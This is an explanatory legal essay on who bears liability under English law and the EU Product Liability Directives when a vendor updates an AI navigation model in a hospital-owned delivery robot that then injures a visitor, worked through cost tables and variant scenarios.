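# Who Is Liable When a Vendor Keeps Updating an AI System That Someone Else Owns

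## When one firm owns the machine and another changes its behaviour

Tort and contract law determine who pays when a machine causes harm after a change to its software. (Tort law deals with compensation between people even if they have no contract with each other, such as a driver and a pedestrian.) The problem arises because many machines now have an owner and a separate firm that can change how they behave. For example, a hospital buys a delivery robot, and months later the company behind its navigation software sends a new version over the network. The robot then no longer behaves quite as it did when the hospital chose it.

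The vendor is the firm that supplies the software and can change it after the sale. The deployer is the person or firm that owns or operates the machine and puts it to use. A third company, the hardware maker, often built the machine's body. An update is any vendor-supplied change to the software, model, settings or instructions once the system is in use.

Hospitals already have this arrangement. Dartmouth Health's *Robots deployed at Dartmouth Hitchcock Medical Center* describes three robots that the hospital acquired to carry medication from the pharmacy to inpatient units, where patients and visitors may come across them. Another robot, Moxi, runs errands for nurses in more than 25 US hospitals. Its vendor, Diligent Robotics, collects data from the whole fleet, retrains a shared model in the cloud and turns the result into software updates, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of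 operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). Diligent built the first Moxi on a wheeled base from another company, Fetch Robotics, which has since changed owners twice.

### What an update can change

The most far-reaching updates replace model weights, the learned numbers that turn camera images into movements. The vendor can't tell from these numbers how the updated robot will behave, so it has to test it. Changes to settings are easier to understand, such as a new top speed, a new minimum distance from walls or a change in how hard a motor corrects an error. If the robot runs on a language model, the vendor may also write system instructions, which are text the model receives with every task. Editing one sentence of this text can change how the robot responds to people in its way.

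*Physical AI* (2026), a book-length survey of robotics by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists what engineers must specify when they update a fleet: the weights, the processing of sensor data, the units and scaling of actions, the controller code and its settings, the motor firmware, and the hardware revisions that the release supports. These parts must be compatible, because new weights combined with an old scaling convention can turn a useful correction into an unintended movement. For example, if the vendor trained the new model so that an output of 1.0 means ten centimetres, but the controller still converts 1.0 to twenty centimetres, the robot moves twice as far as it should, even though the model and the controller each work as designed.

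Changing a robot's behaviour through a cloud service may not require installing anything on the robot. University of Waterloo's *System created for autonomous robot helpers in busy hospitals* (2026) describes ceiling-mounted sensors that communicate with the cloud, which sends the robots their control actions. Whoever runs such a service could change how every robot behaves, even if the hospital refused all updates to its own machines. By contrast, Diligent told The Robot Report that all of Moxi's safety and autonomy functions run on the robot itself, which can finish a delivery without Wi-Fi.

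### What each party can see and do

The vendor knows what it changed and can test it before release. *Physical AI* describes a careful process in which engineers first try the new software on recorded data, in simulation and on test hardware. They then run it on a few supervised robots, with pass marks set beforehand, while others stay on the old release for comparison. If something goes wrong, they stop the rollout and restore the earlier configuration. Even this process can miss problems, because a better average across the fleet can hide a worse result on one version of a gripper, and presumably also at an awkward corner in one hospital.

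The hospital's staff know where people queue at the corner and which door opens into the robot's path. They can supervise the robot, switch it off and, where the vendor allows it, postpone an update, but they are much less likely to be able to examine the new model. An override also gives little practical control unless it can bring the machine to a safe state in the time available. A robot travelling at one metre per second covers the last metre before a visitor in one second, too quickly for a nurse at the far end of the corridor to intervene. The hospital's real control is therefore in deciding whether to accept the new version, if it has that choice.

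*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for new legal infrastructure, treats an AI system as a stack of layers in which different participants hold rights. On that view, recording a downstream firm as the owner does not by itself make the firm responsible for layers it cannot control. That seems right, but it is a proposed principle rather than settled law, and the hospital did choose to run the robot among visitors. The engineering literature does not settle who is liable either. *Physical AI* assigns documentation to model developers, mechanical hazards to hardware makers and day-to-day safeguards to operators, but states that these duties do not determine legal liability. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of clear liability among the social risks of AI in physical machines.

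### The hospital example

Suppose a hospital owns delivery robots, and the vendor pushes a new navigation model to them. The next day, a robot turns a corner too tightly and hits a visitor. The collision also damages a door and the robot.

| Loss | Amount | Who suffers it first |
|---|---|---|
| The visitor's injury | €30,000 | Visitor |
| The visitor's own laptop | €1,500 | Visitor |
| The door | €8,000 | Hospital |
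| The robot | €40,000 | Hospital |
| Two days' lost use | €25,000 | Hospital |

The total is €104,500, of which €31,500 is the visitor's and €73,000 is the hospital's, so the party with the worse injury has the smaller share.

The €25,000 for lost use is harder to classify. Lawyers call a financial loss "pure economic loss" when it does not follow from injury or damage to property. If the new model had only left the robots in their charging bays for two days, the €25,000 would clearly qualify. Here, damage to a robot caused at least some of the loss, so the classification is arguable. It can greatly affect how much the claimant recovers, because English negligence law generally allows recovery of pure economic loss only where the claimant had a special relationship with the defendant.

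Three variants of the accident change who controlled what. The losses stay the same.

- Variant A: the update installs automatically, and the hospital has no chance to refuse or delay it.
- Variant B: the vendor has sent a safety update that would have corrected the cornering. The hospital has postponed it, and the robot is still running the older version when it hits the visitor.
- Variant C: the hospital has retrained the navigation model itself, and the robot is running the retrained model.

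### The legal routes

Liability between the hospital and the vendor depends first on their contract. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which is backed by the Ministry of Justice, issued a legal statement in July 2026 called *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. According to *AI liability*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects firms in an AI supply chain to divide liability mainly through contract terms: warranties, indemnities (promises to cover another party's loss) and limits on what one side can recover. The visitor is not a party to the contract, so as a rule they can't claim under it or lose rights through it.

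Where no contract applies, a claimant usually sues in negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under English law, the claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and fell short of the required standard, and that this failure caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. The visitor might bring such a claim against the hospital over where it let the robots run, or against the vendor over its testing. Proving that either fell short may be hard. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, notes that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict.

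The taskforce suggests that a developer who has actively issued updates to deal with risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman finds this somewhat surprising, since it could reward a vendor for leaving a known fault alone. The firm expects the pressure to issue fixes to be stronger, because a vendor that withholds one may breach a duty it turns out to owe anyway, and the unfixed fault makes an injury, and hence a claim, more likely. That is plausible for a vendor with many robots in public corridors, but less obviously true of one that has stopped selling a product and no longer wants to support it.

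Under the EU's 1985 strict liability rules, summarised in EUR-Lex's *Defective products*, a producer may have to pay for death, personal injury or damage to private property even if it was not negligent or at fault. The victim must still prove that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety the law entitles people to expect, and link the defect to the damage. *Product Liability*, a briefing from the European policy institute cep, explains that product liability covers damage to people and to other objects, while complaints about the purchased item itself normally go to the seller under a warranty, and only the seller's contract partner can make them.

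When more than one firm is liable for the same injury, joint and several liability lets the victim collect full compensation from any one of them. Suppose a court held both the hospital and the vendor liable for the visitor's €31,500. The visitor could collect the whole sum from the hospital, which would then have to seek the vendor's share through recourse, the right of a party that has paid the victim to recover from another liable party. If the vendor's share were 60 per cent, the hospital could recover €18,900, provided the vendor was solvent and no contract term prevented it. The rule therefore shifts the risk of a bankrupt or distant vendor from the visitor to the hospital.

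The taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals in England, using a diagnostic tool from an outside developer. The trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even after taking all reasonable steps, and would have to seek a contribution from the developer. But the trust owes that duty to patients, and the person in the corridor was a visitor, so the example does not apply directly.

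Claimants who were careless themselves may receive less. Pinsent Masons reports that, according to the taskforce's statement, such contributory negligence can reduce liability in English law but never extinguish it. The statement's examples are ignoring supplied warnings and failing to intervene when errors first emerge. Under the preamble to the 1985 Directive, reproduced by EU Monitor, a court may reduce the producer's liability or disallow it altogether because of the injured person's negligence. Other people's contributions to the damage do not reduce the producer's liability to the victim.

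### Product or service

Strict product liability applies only to products, so much depends on whether software counts as one. Britain's current regime typically covers AI only inside a tangible product, not pure software or most standalone services, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). A navigation model that was in the robot on the day of sale is easily covered. A model that the vendor sends two years later, or runs in the cloud, is harder to classify. If a court treats it as part of the robot, the visitor can rely on strict liability. If the court treats it as a separate service, the visitor may have to prove carelessness, while the vendor holds the test records. The Law Commission, the official law reform body for England and Wales, provisionally proposes to treat software and AI systems as products however the supplier delivers them.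 Consultation on its *Product liability* project runs until 14 January 2027, and the final report is due late that year. The new EU Directive already includes software.

### The factory-gate principle

Even if software counts as a product, courts must still decide at which moment to judge its safety. Under the older approach, the factory-gate principle, they judge a product as it was when it left the manufacturer. *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) includes the time when the producer put the product into circulation among the circumstances that determine how much safety people may expect. Article 7 adds a defence for a producer who proves that the defect probably did not exist at that time. American law has a similar rule. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, which ties defectiveness to "the time of sale or distribution".

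The principle makes sense for a ladder. Once the ladder has left the factory, the manufacturer can't stop the buyer from leaving it in the rain or sawing off a rung, and it would be harsh to make the manufacturer pay for the harm either one causes.

The principle is hard to apply to a delivery robot because the vendor still has access to it after the sale. If the robot was safe when the hospital bought it and an overnight update made it dangerous, a literal reading of Article 7 gives the producer the defence that the defect did not exist when the robot was put into circulation. The visitor's lawyer could reply that each update is a new product with its own date of circulation. That reply works only if the court accepts software as a product, and the court would still have to decide which version, of perhaps dozens, caused the accident.

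Under Article 6 of the 1985 Directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one later enters circulation. A vendor that improves its model for new customers but does not update the old robots can invoke that rule, even if the update would have cost almost nothing to send. Someone injured by an old robot would then have to try negligence.

Time limits raise a similar difficulty. British product liability claims expire ten years after supply, and the Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) question how that period should work for products that change through repeated updates. Izquierdo Grau considers a ten-year period from first marketing unsuitable for products that keep learning, because their features may change during that time, and argues that the crucial factor for liability is whether the product remains within the manufacturer's control. The new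 EU Directive moves in that direction. *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (Wagner, 2024) describes it as relaxing the old focus on when a product was marketed to account for the manufacturer's continued control.

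## How the EU Product Liability Directive ties liability to control over updates

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 Directive for products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. Liability remains strict. The biggest change for the hospital's robots is that a vendor who can still send updates may be liable for a defect that appears years after the sale.

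Member states must write these rules into national law, and with few exceptions they may not give victims more or less protection than the Directive does. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for the operators of AI systems, which would have put the burden on deployers such as the hospital. The Commission chose to update manufacturers' liability instead. Wagner thinks the Commission was right, because digital products take control away from the user. In a self-driving car, for example, the firm behind the software, rather than the driver, decides how fast the car goes and where. The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims against users and manufacturers easier to prove, but withdrew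 it on 6 October 2025 (*Trustworthy Agentic AI*, 2026).

### Software and services that count as products

Article 4(1) of the Directive includes software in the definition of a product. According to Recital 13 (recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles), software is a product whether it is stored on a device, runs in the cloud or is supplied as software as a service, meaning a subscription to a program on the supplier's computers. The software's developer counts as a manufacturer. The robot's navigation model is therefore a product on the day of sale, and so is the updated version that arrives two years later.

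The Directive does not treat information as a product, and recital 13 gives e-books, media files and "mere source code" as examples. Wagner finds the last example unclear, since all software runs on source code, and suggests limiting the exclusion to pure information, such as bad medical advice in a newspaper. The exclusion could matter for robots that run on language models, because their system instructions are ordinary sentences, which a vendor might call information. A court would probably treat the instructions as part of the robot, since they steer it and Article 4(4) defines a component as any item, "tangible or intangible", that is part of a product or connected to it.

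The Directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A vendor that builds such software into a robot and sells the robot can still be liable for defects in the software.

The Directive doesn't cover services as such, but Article 4(3) brings in "related services", which are digital services without which a product could not perform one or more of its functions, such as live traffic data for a navigation system. If the product's manufacturer controls the service, the law treats it as a component. The University of Waterloo's hospital robots receive their control actions from the cloud and could not drive without them, so the cloud service would qualify if the robots' manufacturer supplied or approved it. Internet access doesn't qualify, but a robot that becomes dangerous when its connection drops may itself be defective.

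A vendor might also sell deliveries rather than robots. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026), which is mainly about chatbots and social media, tentatively proposes distinguishing software as a service from a genuine service by whether the provider offers the software as a tool for the customer or uses it to deliver something else. A hospital that directs its robots through the vendor's web application is using a tool. If the vendor's own staff run the robots and charge per delivery, the vendor is more like a courier providing a service.

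Even the courier may be liable as a manufacturer. In *Veedfald* (2001), the EU Court of Justice considered a defective liquid that one hospital made and another, run by the same municipality, used in treatment. The European Law Institute suggests that, by extension, a firm could be liable for defective software it develops for its own services. The Court has not decided whether this applies when the software and the service are closely interwoven. This uncertainty matters less for robots than for chatbots, because a robot is a product however the vendor describes its business.

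### What counts as control

Article 4(5) of the Directive defines "manufacturer's control" in two ways. A manufacturer has control if it adds, supplies or changes part of the product, or agrees to another firm doing so. It also has control if it has "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", either itself or through someone else.

The ability to supply updates is a low threshold for control. A vendor that has sent nothing for three years still has control if it could send an update tomorrow. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning*, describes this part of the definition as covering manufacturers that supply updates, but the text also covers those that are able to and don't. *Product Risks Today* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, follows the text in treating the ability to supply updates as enough to retain control.

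Under Recital 18, a manufacturer consents to another firm's software if it approves that firm's updates for its appliance or presents that firm's component as part of the product. It does not consent merely by leaving a technical connection open, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid others. Recital 50 gives the example of a smart television presented by its manufacturer as including a video app, which the buyer has to download from another company's website. If the app is defective, the television manufacturer and the company that made the app are both liable.

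Suppose a vendor advertises its hospital robot as coming with another firm's lift-booking app. If an update to the app sends the robot into an occupied lift and someone is injured, the vendor could be liable. If the hospital had chosen the app itself and connected it through an open interface, the vendor would have a good argument that it never consented to the connection.

A manufacturer that can send updates to a robot has control over the robot, but under recital 50, its control over a particular piece of software in the robot depends on whether it supplied that software or agreed to its supply.

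### How the vendor loses the factory-gate defence

Assume that the vendor sells the hospital's robots under its own name, which makes it the manufacturer of the whole machine.

The visitor must first show that the robot was defective. Under Article 7(1) of the Directive, a product is still defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and now also if it lacks the safety that the law requires. Courts apply the expectations of the public at large, and a warning in the manual cannot make an otherwise defective robot safe. Under Article 7(2)(c), courts must also consider how any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale affects the product. According to recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm, so the vendor can't defend itself by showing that its engineers didn't expect what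 the model did.

This is less strict than it sounds. Wagner points out that a claim about a product's design usually requires a standard for how safe the design should have been. German courts have set that standard by comparing the risk with the cost of avoiding it, much as they would in a negligence case, although France's highest civil court has refused to weigh risks against benefits for medicines. The visitor may therefore have to show that slower cornering would have prevented the collision without slowing deliveries unreasonably.

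Under Article 7(2)(e), courts consider when the product reached the market or, if the manufacturer retained control, when it left that control. If the vendor can still update the robot on the day of the accident, the robot has not yet left the vendor's control. The sensible reading is that the court should judge the robot as it was when it hit the visitor, though the article does not say this explicitly.

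The vendor may reply that the robot was safe when it was sold. Article 11(1)(c) keeps this later-defect defence from the 1985 Directive. But Article 11(2) removes the defence if the defect results from one of four causes within the manufacturer's control:

- a related service
- software, including updates and upgrades
- a lack of updates necessary to maintain safety
- a substantial modification, which is a change large enough for the law to treat the result as a new product.

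The table shows how the defence applies to four ways the hospital's robot could become dangerous. The entries for the 1985 Directive assume a literal reading and no separate claim that the update is itself a product.

| Cause of the danger | Later-defect defence, 1985 | Later-defect defence, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the model on the day of sale | No | No |
| A flaw in an update from the vendor | Yes | No |
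| No safety update from the vendor, although one was necessary | Yes | No |
| A wheel that the hospital allowed to wear out | Yes | Yes |

The worn wheel shows that the vendor does not become the robot's insurer merely by staying connected to it. Izquierdo Grau cites an earlier article by Wagner for the view that the later date for judging defects applies only to software, and that courts should judge hardware as it was when sold. Article 7(2)(e) does not make that distinction, but the list in Article 11(2) leads to much the same result.

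The wording of national laws could still extend the vendor's liability. The German government's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a bill introduced in February, removed the defence if the manufacturer had kept control over the product and the defect came from software. The Directive removes it only if the cause of the defect was itself within the manufacturer's control. Suppose the hospital installs another company's route planner without the vendor's consent, and the planner drives the robot into someone. The vendor should keep its defence under the Directive but would lose it under a literal reading of the bill, because the vendor could still update the robot and the fault was in software.

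Under Article 11(1)(e), a manufacturer also avoids liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a vendor cannot rely on its own ignorance. The 1985 Directive applied this test when the product entered circulation, and the new Directive extends it to the period during which the manufacturer has control.

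For example, suppose the vendor sells a robot in 2027, researchers publish a test in 2029 that exposes cornering faults in such models, and the robot injures someone in 2031. Under the old rule, the defence depended on what was discoverable in 2027. Now the 2029 test counts against the vendor. The article joins the time of launch and the period of control with "or", so the vendor could argue that it need only prove that the fault was undiscoverable at launch. Recital 52 weakens that argument because it refers only to the period of control. Member states may exclude the defence for certain categories of product.

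### Proving a defect without knowing the version

The visitor may know little more than the time of the collision. By the time a lawyer gets involved, the robot may have received two more updates, and the hospital may not know which model the robot was running that morning.

The visitor can use Article 9 of the Directive to find out. The visitor must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, perhaps a medical report and footage from a corridor camera. The court then orders the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The vendor may have to compile its records into a new document, such as a table of which version each robot ran and when. The court can also require the vendor to present technical evidence in an understandable form.

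For AI products, Freshfields expects disclosure to extend to test reports, training data and source code. Courts can restrict who sees trade secrets. The firm noted in an earlier post, *Product Risks Today* (2024), that most continental European countries lack a sophisticated disclosure system, so it's unclear how well their courts will balance disclosure against the protection of trade secrets.

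The visitor may still be unable to obtain some evidence. The disclosure duty in Article 9 applies to the defendant, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the visitor sues only the vendor and the driving log is on the hospital's server, the Directive does not help the visitor obtain it. The vendor may also have deleted its records before anyone complained.

Article 10 starts from the ordinary rule that the claimant proves the defect, the damage and the link between them. It then adds presumptions, which the defendant can rebut. A court must presume a defect in any of these cases:

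- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent this kind of harm. This includes a missing logging function that the law requires.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

Recital 46 gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A robot that drives into a stationary person seems similar, but one that clips someone at a blind corner is harder to classify because the vendor can argue that the person stepped into its path.

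Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, as a bruised hip would be for a steering fault.

Article 10(4) probably matters most for AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of such complexity, and claimants do not have to explain how the AI system works. Freshfields calls the result a de facto reversal of the burden of proof. Heise's *Update for liability law* reports that Germany's chambers of commerce and bar association complained of the same effect in their government's draft law.

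The burden of proof shifts to the vendor only after the injured person shows that a defect is likely. A visitor who can show only that they fell near a robot has not done that. Footage of a tight turn, together with months of wider turns at the same corner, might be enough. The vendor, which has the test results, would then have to prove that the robot was safe.

Under the new Directive, the visitor may not need to identify which version the robot was running. The visitor can argue that every version it could have been running came from the vendor, and that the turn was unsafe in all of them. Under the factory-gate principle, the outcome could depend on the version. The version still matters under the Directive if the hospital may have changed the software itself, or if it failed to install an update.

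### Why a fix does not prove that the old version was defective

Article 7(3) of the new Directive keeps the 1985 rule that a better product cannot be the "sole reason" for finding a defect, and expressly applies it to updates. If a vendor widens a robot's turns a week after a collision, that change alone cannot establish that the earlier turns were too tight. Without this rule, each improvement would expose the vendor to claims over every machine still running the previous version. Some vendors would respond by holding back improvements or describing them as vaguely as possible.

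The word "sole" still allows the update to be used as evidence. Suppose the new model reduces near misses from three to two per thousand deliveries. That is an improvement, but it does little to show whether three was unacceptable. A release note about robots cutting corners near pedestrians would be more damaging, especially if the vendor had received two reports of such incidents before the visitor's accident. The visitor could request the note and the reports through disclosure.

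Article 7(2)(g) also requires courts to consider recalls and other safety interventions, including those by the manufacturer. An urgent safety update arguably counts as one. Under Recital 34, an intervention does not by itself create a presumption of defect, so a court can consider the update but needs more than that to find against the vendor.

### Whether vendors have a duty to update

Recital 51 ends by stating that the Directive imposes no obligation to provide updates. Yet under Article 11(2)(c), a manufacturer loses the later-defect defence if the product is defective because it lacks an update necessary to maintain safety. Wagner reads the article as an implied duty to update and calls the sentence in the recital a mystery. The International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive* states that manufacturers who can keep their software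 safe through updates are obliged to do so. Freshfields wrote in 2024 that the rule might effectively create an obligation, and by 2026 was describing a de facto one.

The recital and the lawyers can both be right because they use "obligation" in different senses. The hospital cannot use the Directive to demand a new navigation model. As Wagner notes, a claim for the update itself has to come from a contract, for which consumers have separate EU rules on digital content. The Directive has no effect until someone suffers damage. A vendor could decide that paying occasional claims costs less than maintaining an old model, or it could take the old robots out of service. But it can't leave a robot in use without a necessary safety update and then rely on how safe the robot was when new.

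The duty is also narrower in practice than some of these descriptions suggest. Article 11(2)(c) only removes a defence, so the visitor still has to prove a defect. The provision covers updates that *maintain* safety. Under Article 7(3), a robot sold in 2027 that works as well in 2031 as it did at first is not defective merely because the vendor now has a safer model.

The Directive does not settle whether the public may expect more of the old robot by the time of the accident. A court that judges the robot as of that day could apply the expectations of 2031, which would support Freshfields' view that vendors must keep up with current safety standards. The court could instead ask what people may expect of a four-year-old robot, which seems fairer to the vendor, since recital 30 includes a product's expected lifespan among the relevant considerations.

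The parties could also dispute which fixes count. Recital 51 is mostly about security vulnerabilities, so a vendor could argue that a correction to the robot's cornering does not count. But the article itself refers to safety without that restriction. Since recitals help to interpret articles but do not normally override them, the visitor has the better argument.

Wagner notes that the Directive does not adopt the wider post-sale duties found in product safety law, such as monitoring products in use and collecting complaints. Other laws, including the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, impose duties of their own. But the Directive still gives a vendor a reason to monitor its robots, because a vendor that never looks at incident reports will not know which updates they need and can still be liable under the Directive.

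### When control ends

If the ability to send an update is enough for control, a vendor may have control for as long as it exists. Announcing the end of support would not change this if the vendor still had the update server and the cryptographic keys the robot requires to accept new software. Even disconnecting the robot from the network might not end the vendor's control, because Article 4(5) refers to the ability to *supply* an update, and the vendor could still offer the hospital a file to install by hand. Heise reports that the German industry association Bitkom criticised the unclear liability periods for software updates, and the directive's wording supports that criticism.

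A vendor could try to end its control by destroying the keys. It could then no longer supply updates, so their absence would be outside its control. This would be bad for safety, because the vendor would gain legal protection by making its robots impossible to repair. A court could avoid this result by applying Article 7(2)(e), under which it would judge the robot at the moment the vendor's control ended. A connected robot that will foreseeably need security fixes but can no longer receive them may already be defective at that moment. It is uncertain whether courts will accept this argument.

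Under Article 17 of the Directive, claims expire ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years for injuries that are slow to emerge, unless the claimant has already started proceedings. An ordinary update does not restart the period, although a substantial modification can. If the hospital's robot reached the market on 10 January 2027, the vendor sends a faulty update in December 2036, and the robot hits someone in February 2037, the claim over the robot has expired even though the faulty software is two months old. The claimant could argue that the update is a separate product with its own ten-year period. Recital 58 refers only to the period for the original product, so it does not clearly exclude that argument.

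The European Law Institute proposed exempting damage caused by machine learning from the ten-year limit, but lawmakers did not adopt the proposal. Izquierdo Grau, who criticises the fixed period, concedes that ten years may be long enough because technology becomes obsolete quickly. This argument is more convincing for a phone than for a hospital robot, which may stay in use as long as the vendor keeps improving its software.

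### The visitor's claim when the update installs automatically

In variant A, the hospital cannot refuse the update. The Directive covers the visitor's €30,000 injury, and the €1,500 laptop too, unless the visitor uses it exclusively for work.

The visitor has a strong claim against the vendor. The robot took the corner safely under the old model and too tightly under the new one, which is good evidence of a defect. The injury is also typical of a steering fault. The vendor can't rely on the robot having been safe when it was sold, because the vendor's own update caused the defect. The vendor could still try to prove that nobody could have discovered the fault, but this will be difficult if an ordinary simulation of a hospital corner reveals it.

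The hospital may have contributed to the injury by letting robots use a crowded corridor, but under Article 13(1) this does not reduce what the vendor owes the visitor. A liability cap in the vendor's contract with the hospital does not reduce it either, because Article 15 prevents contracts from limiting the injured person's claim. Only the visitor's own fault can reduce the amount. If the visitor had been running while looking at a phone and a court set their share of the fault at 20 per cent, the vendor would pay €25,200 instead of €31,500.

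The hospital is not liable under the Directive merely because it owns the robot. To recover damages from the hospital, the visitor would need a claim under national law, usually in negligence.

### The visitor's claim when the hospital postpones the update

Under the Directive, whether the vendor or the hospital should pay in variant B depends on where the danger came from, even though the vendor sent the safety update.

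Suppose the older model always cornered too tightly, and the vendor discovered this only after several months. The defect was in software that the vendor supplied, and sending a correction does not change that, although the visitor must prove the defect with more than the existence of the update. The hospital's delay is an omission by a third party. Under Article 13(1), such an omission does not reduce the visitor's claim, so the vendor owes the full €31,500. The German government's bill contained the same rule.

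Suppose that the older model was safe until attackers found a way to feed false positions to the robot's sensors, and that the vendor could not reasonably have been expected to protect against this at the time of sale. The vendor sends a security update, but the hospital postpones it. The robot is now unsafe only because it lacks the update. Under Recital 51, the manufacturer should not be liable if installation is beyond its control, for example when the owner does not install a safety update. The vendor can therefore use the later-defect defence again, and the visitor may have to sue the hospital for carelessly delaying the update.

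A vendor in the first situation might also cite recital 51, but that recital concerns liability for missing updates. It does not remove the vendor's liability for a flaw that was already in its software.

Even in the second situation, the visitor could reply that the vendor chose to include a postpone button and could have made the robot slow down or stop until the hospital installed an urgent fix. Article 7(2)(b) requires courts to consider reasonably foreseeable use, and busy hospitals will foreseeably postpone updates. A robot that keeps driving at full speed with a known vulnerability could be defective for that reason alone. This argument would be stronger if the vendor's records showed that many customers were slow to install updates, and weaker if an automatic stop could leave a patient without urgent medication.

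The outcome would also be different if the injured person had ignored the update. Under Article 13(2) and recital 55, a court may reduce or reject the claim of an injured person who negligently failed to install an update. A car owner who dismissed a braking update for months could lose some or all of their compensation after a crash. A pedestrian hit by the same car would not, and neither would the hospital's visitor, who had no access to the robot's update screen.

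After paying the visitor, the vendor may want the hospital to contribute because of its delay. Article 14 of the Directive provides a right of recourse only between the firms that the Directive makes liable, which do not include a hospital that merely uses a robot. Article 13(1) leaves other recourse claims to national law. If that law assigned 40 per cent of the responsibility to the hospital, the vendor could recover €12,600 of the €31,500, unless their contract provided otherwise.

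## Who counts as the manufacturer after a change, and which losses the Directive leaves out

A vendor that sells the complete robot under its own name is clearly the manufacturer. But for many robots, one company sells the machine, another supplies and updates the navigation model, and the hospital or a contractor may later retrain the model. The European Union's Directive can make several of them liable to the visitor, but the hospital cannot use it to recover its own losses.

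### Hardware makers and software vendors

Under Article 8(1), the manufacturer of a defective product is liable for the damage the product causes, including damage from a defective component that the manufacturer added or agreed to. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the product defective. If the hardware maker sells the robot and agrees that the vendor will keep updating the navigation model, both companies are liable for damage from a faulty update, even if nobody at the hardware maker saw the update.

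The German government's bill gives the example of a self-driving car that causes an accident when its navigation service suddenly fails. The carmaker and the service provider are both liable if the carmaker agreed to the connection. The car's keeper and driver may also be liable under road traffic law. The motor insurer can pay the victim and then claim the money back from the two companies.

A company also counts as a manufacturer if it puts its name on a product that someone else made, or lets someone else put it there. A vendor whose logo covers the front of the robot could be liable if a wheel falls off. A small label crediting the vendor with the navigation software probably wouldn't make it liable for the wheel, because the label doesn't suggest that the vendor built the wheels.

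If the hospital installs the vendor's software without the hardware maker's agreement, the hardware maker can usually avoid liability for faults in the software. Under recital 36, the visitor can still claim from the vendor, because the software is a product in its own right.

Article 11(1)(f) gives component makers a defence if the robot's defect is due to the robot's design or to the instructions they received from its manufacturer. Suppose the hardware maker told the vendor that the robot was 60 centimetres wide, then fitted side panels that made it 70. The robot now passes five centimetres closer to people than the model calculates. If the vendor proves this, it owes the visitor nothing, and the hardware maker remains liable.

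A mismatch between a new model and an old controller is harder to judge, because each may work as designed. The vendor can rely on the defence if the hardware maker's documentation gave the wrong scale for movements, but not if the vendor misread correct documentation. The defence suits a supplier that builds to order better than a vendor that decides for itself when to send a new model, because nobody gave the vendor instructions for that model.

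### Sharing the cost

When several companies are liable under the Directive, Article 12(1) lets the visitor collect the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek recourse from the others under Article 14, but national law determines each company's share. Under the German bill, the shares depend mainly on how far each party caused the damage. If the hardware maker had paid the visitor's €31,500 and a court assigned 70 per cent to the vendor, the hardware maker could recover €22,050 from the vendor.

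Article 12(2) lets a hardware maker waive this right against a software vendor that was a micro or small enterprise when it placed the software on the market. Under the EU's definition, that means fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, counting partner and linked companies. According to recital 54, the waiver is meant to support innovation by small software companies, and it leaves victims no worse off because the hardware maker is liable to them anyway.

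The waiver doesn't stop the visitor from suing the vendor directly, so how much each company ends up paying may depend on which one the visitor sues. With the same 70 per cent share, the vendor pays nothing if the visitor sues the hardware maker. If the visitor sues the vendor, the vendor pays €31,500 and can recover only the hardware maker's share of €9,450, unless their contract also covers that case.

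It's also unclear how the size limit applies to a vendor that grows. Suppose it has 30 staff when the robot goes on sale and 400 when it sends a faulty model four years later. The waiver still applies if the new model is a version of the same component, but not if a court considers it a new component.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the visitor can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, a company that stores and dispatches the product may be liable instead. Updates make this risky for importers because Article 11(2) removes the later-defect defence from every liable company, including the importer, when the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control. An importer that brought in a safe robot in 2027 may therefore have to pay for damage caused by a defective update that the foreign vendor sent straight to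 the robot in 2031.

### When a change creates a new product

Under Article 4(18), whether a change counts as a substantial modification depends first on any threshold in product safety law. If there is none, the change must meet two conditions:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the level of risk.

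The table applies these conditions to four possible updates to a medication robot.

| Update | Foreseen in the risk assessment? | New or greater risk? | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoother turns at the same speed | No | No | No |
| Top speed doubled, within the range assessed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Top speed doubled, beyond the range assessed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Robot can now pull occupied beds | No | Yes | Yes |

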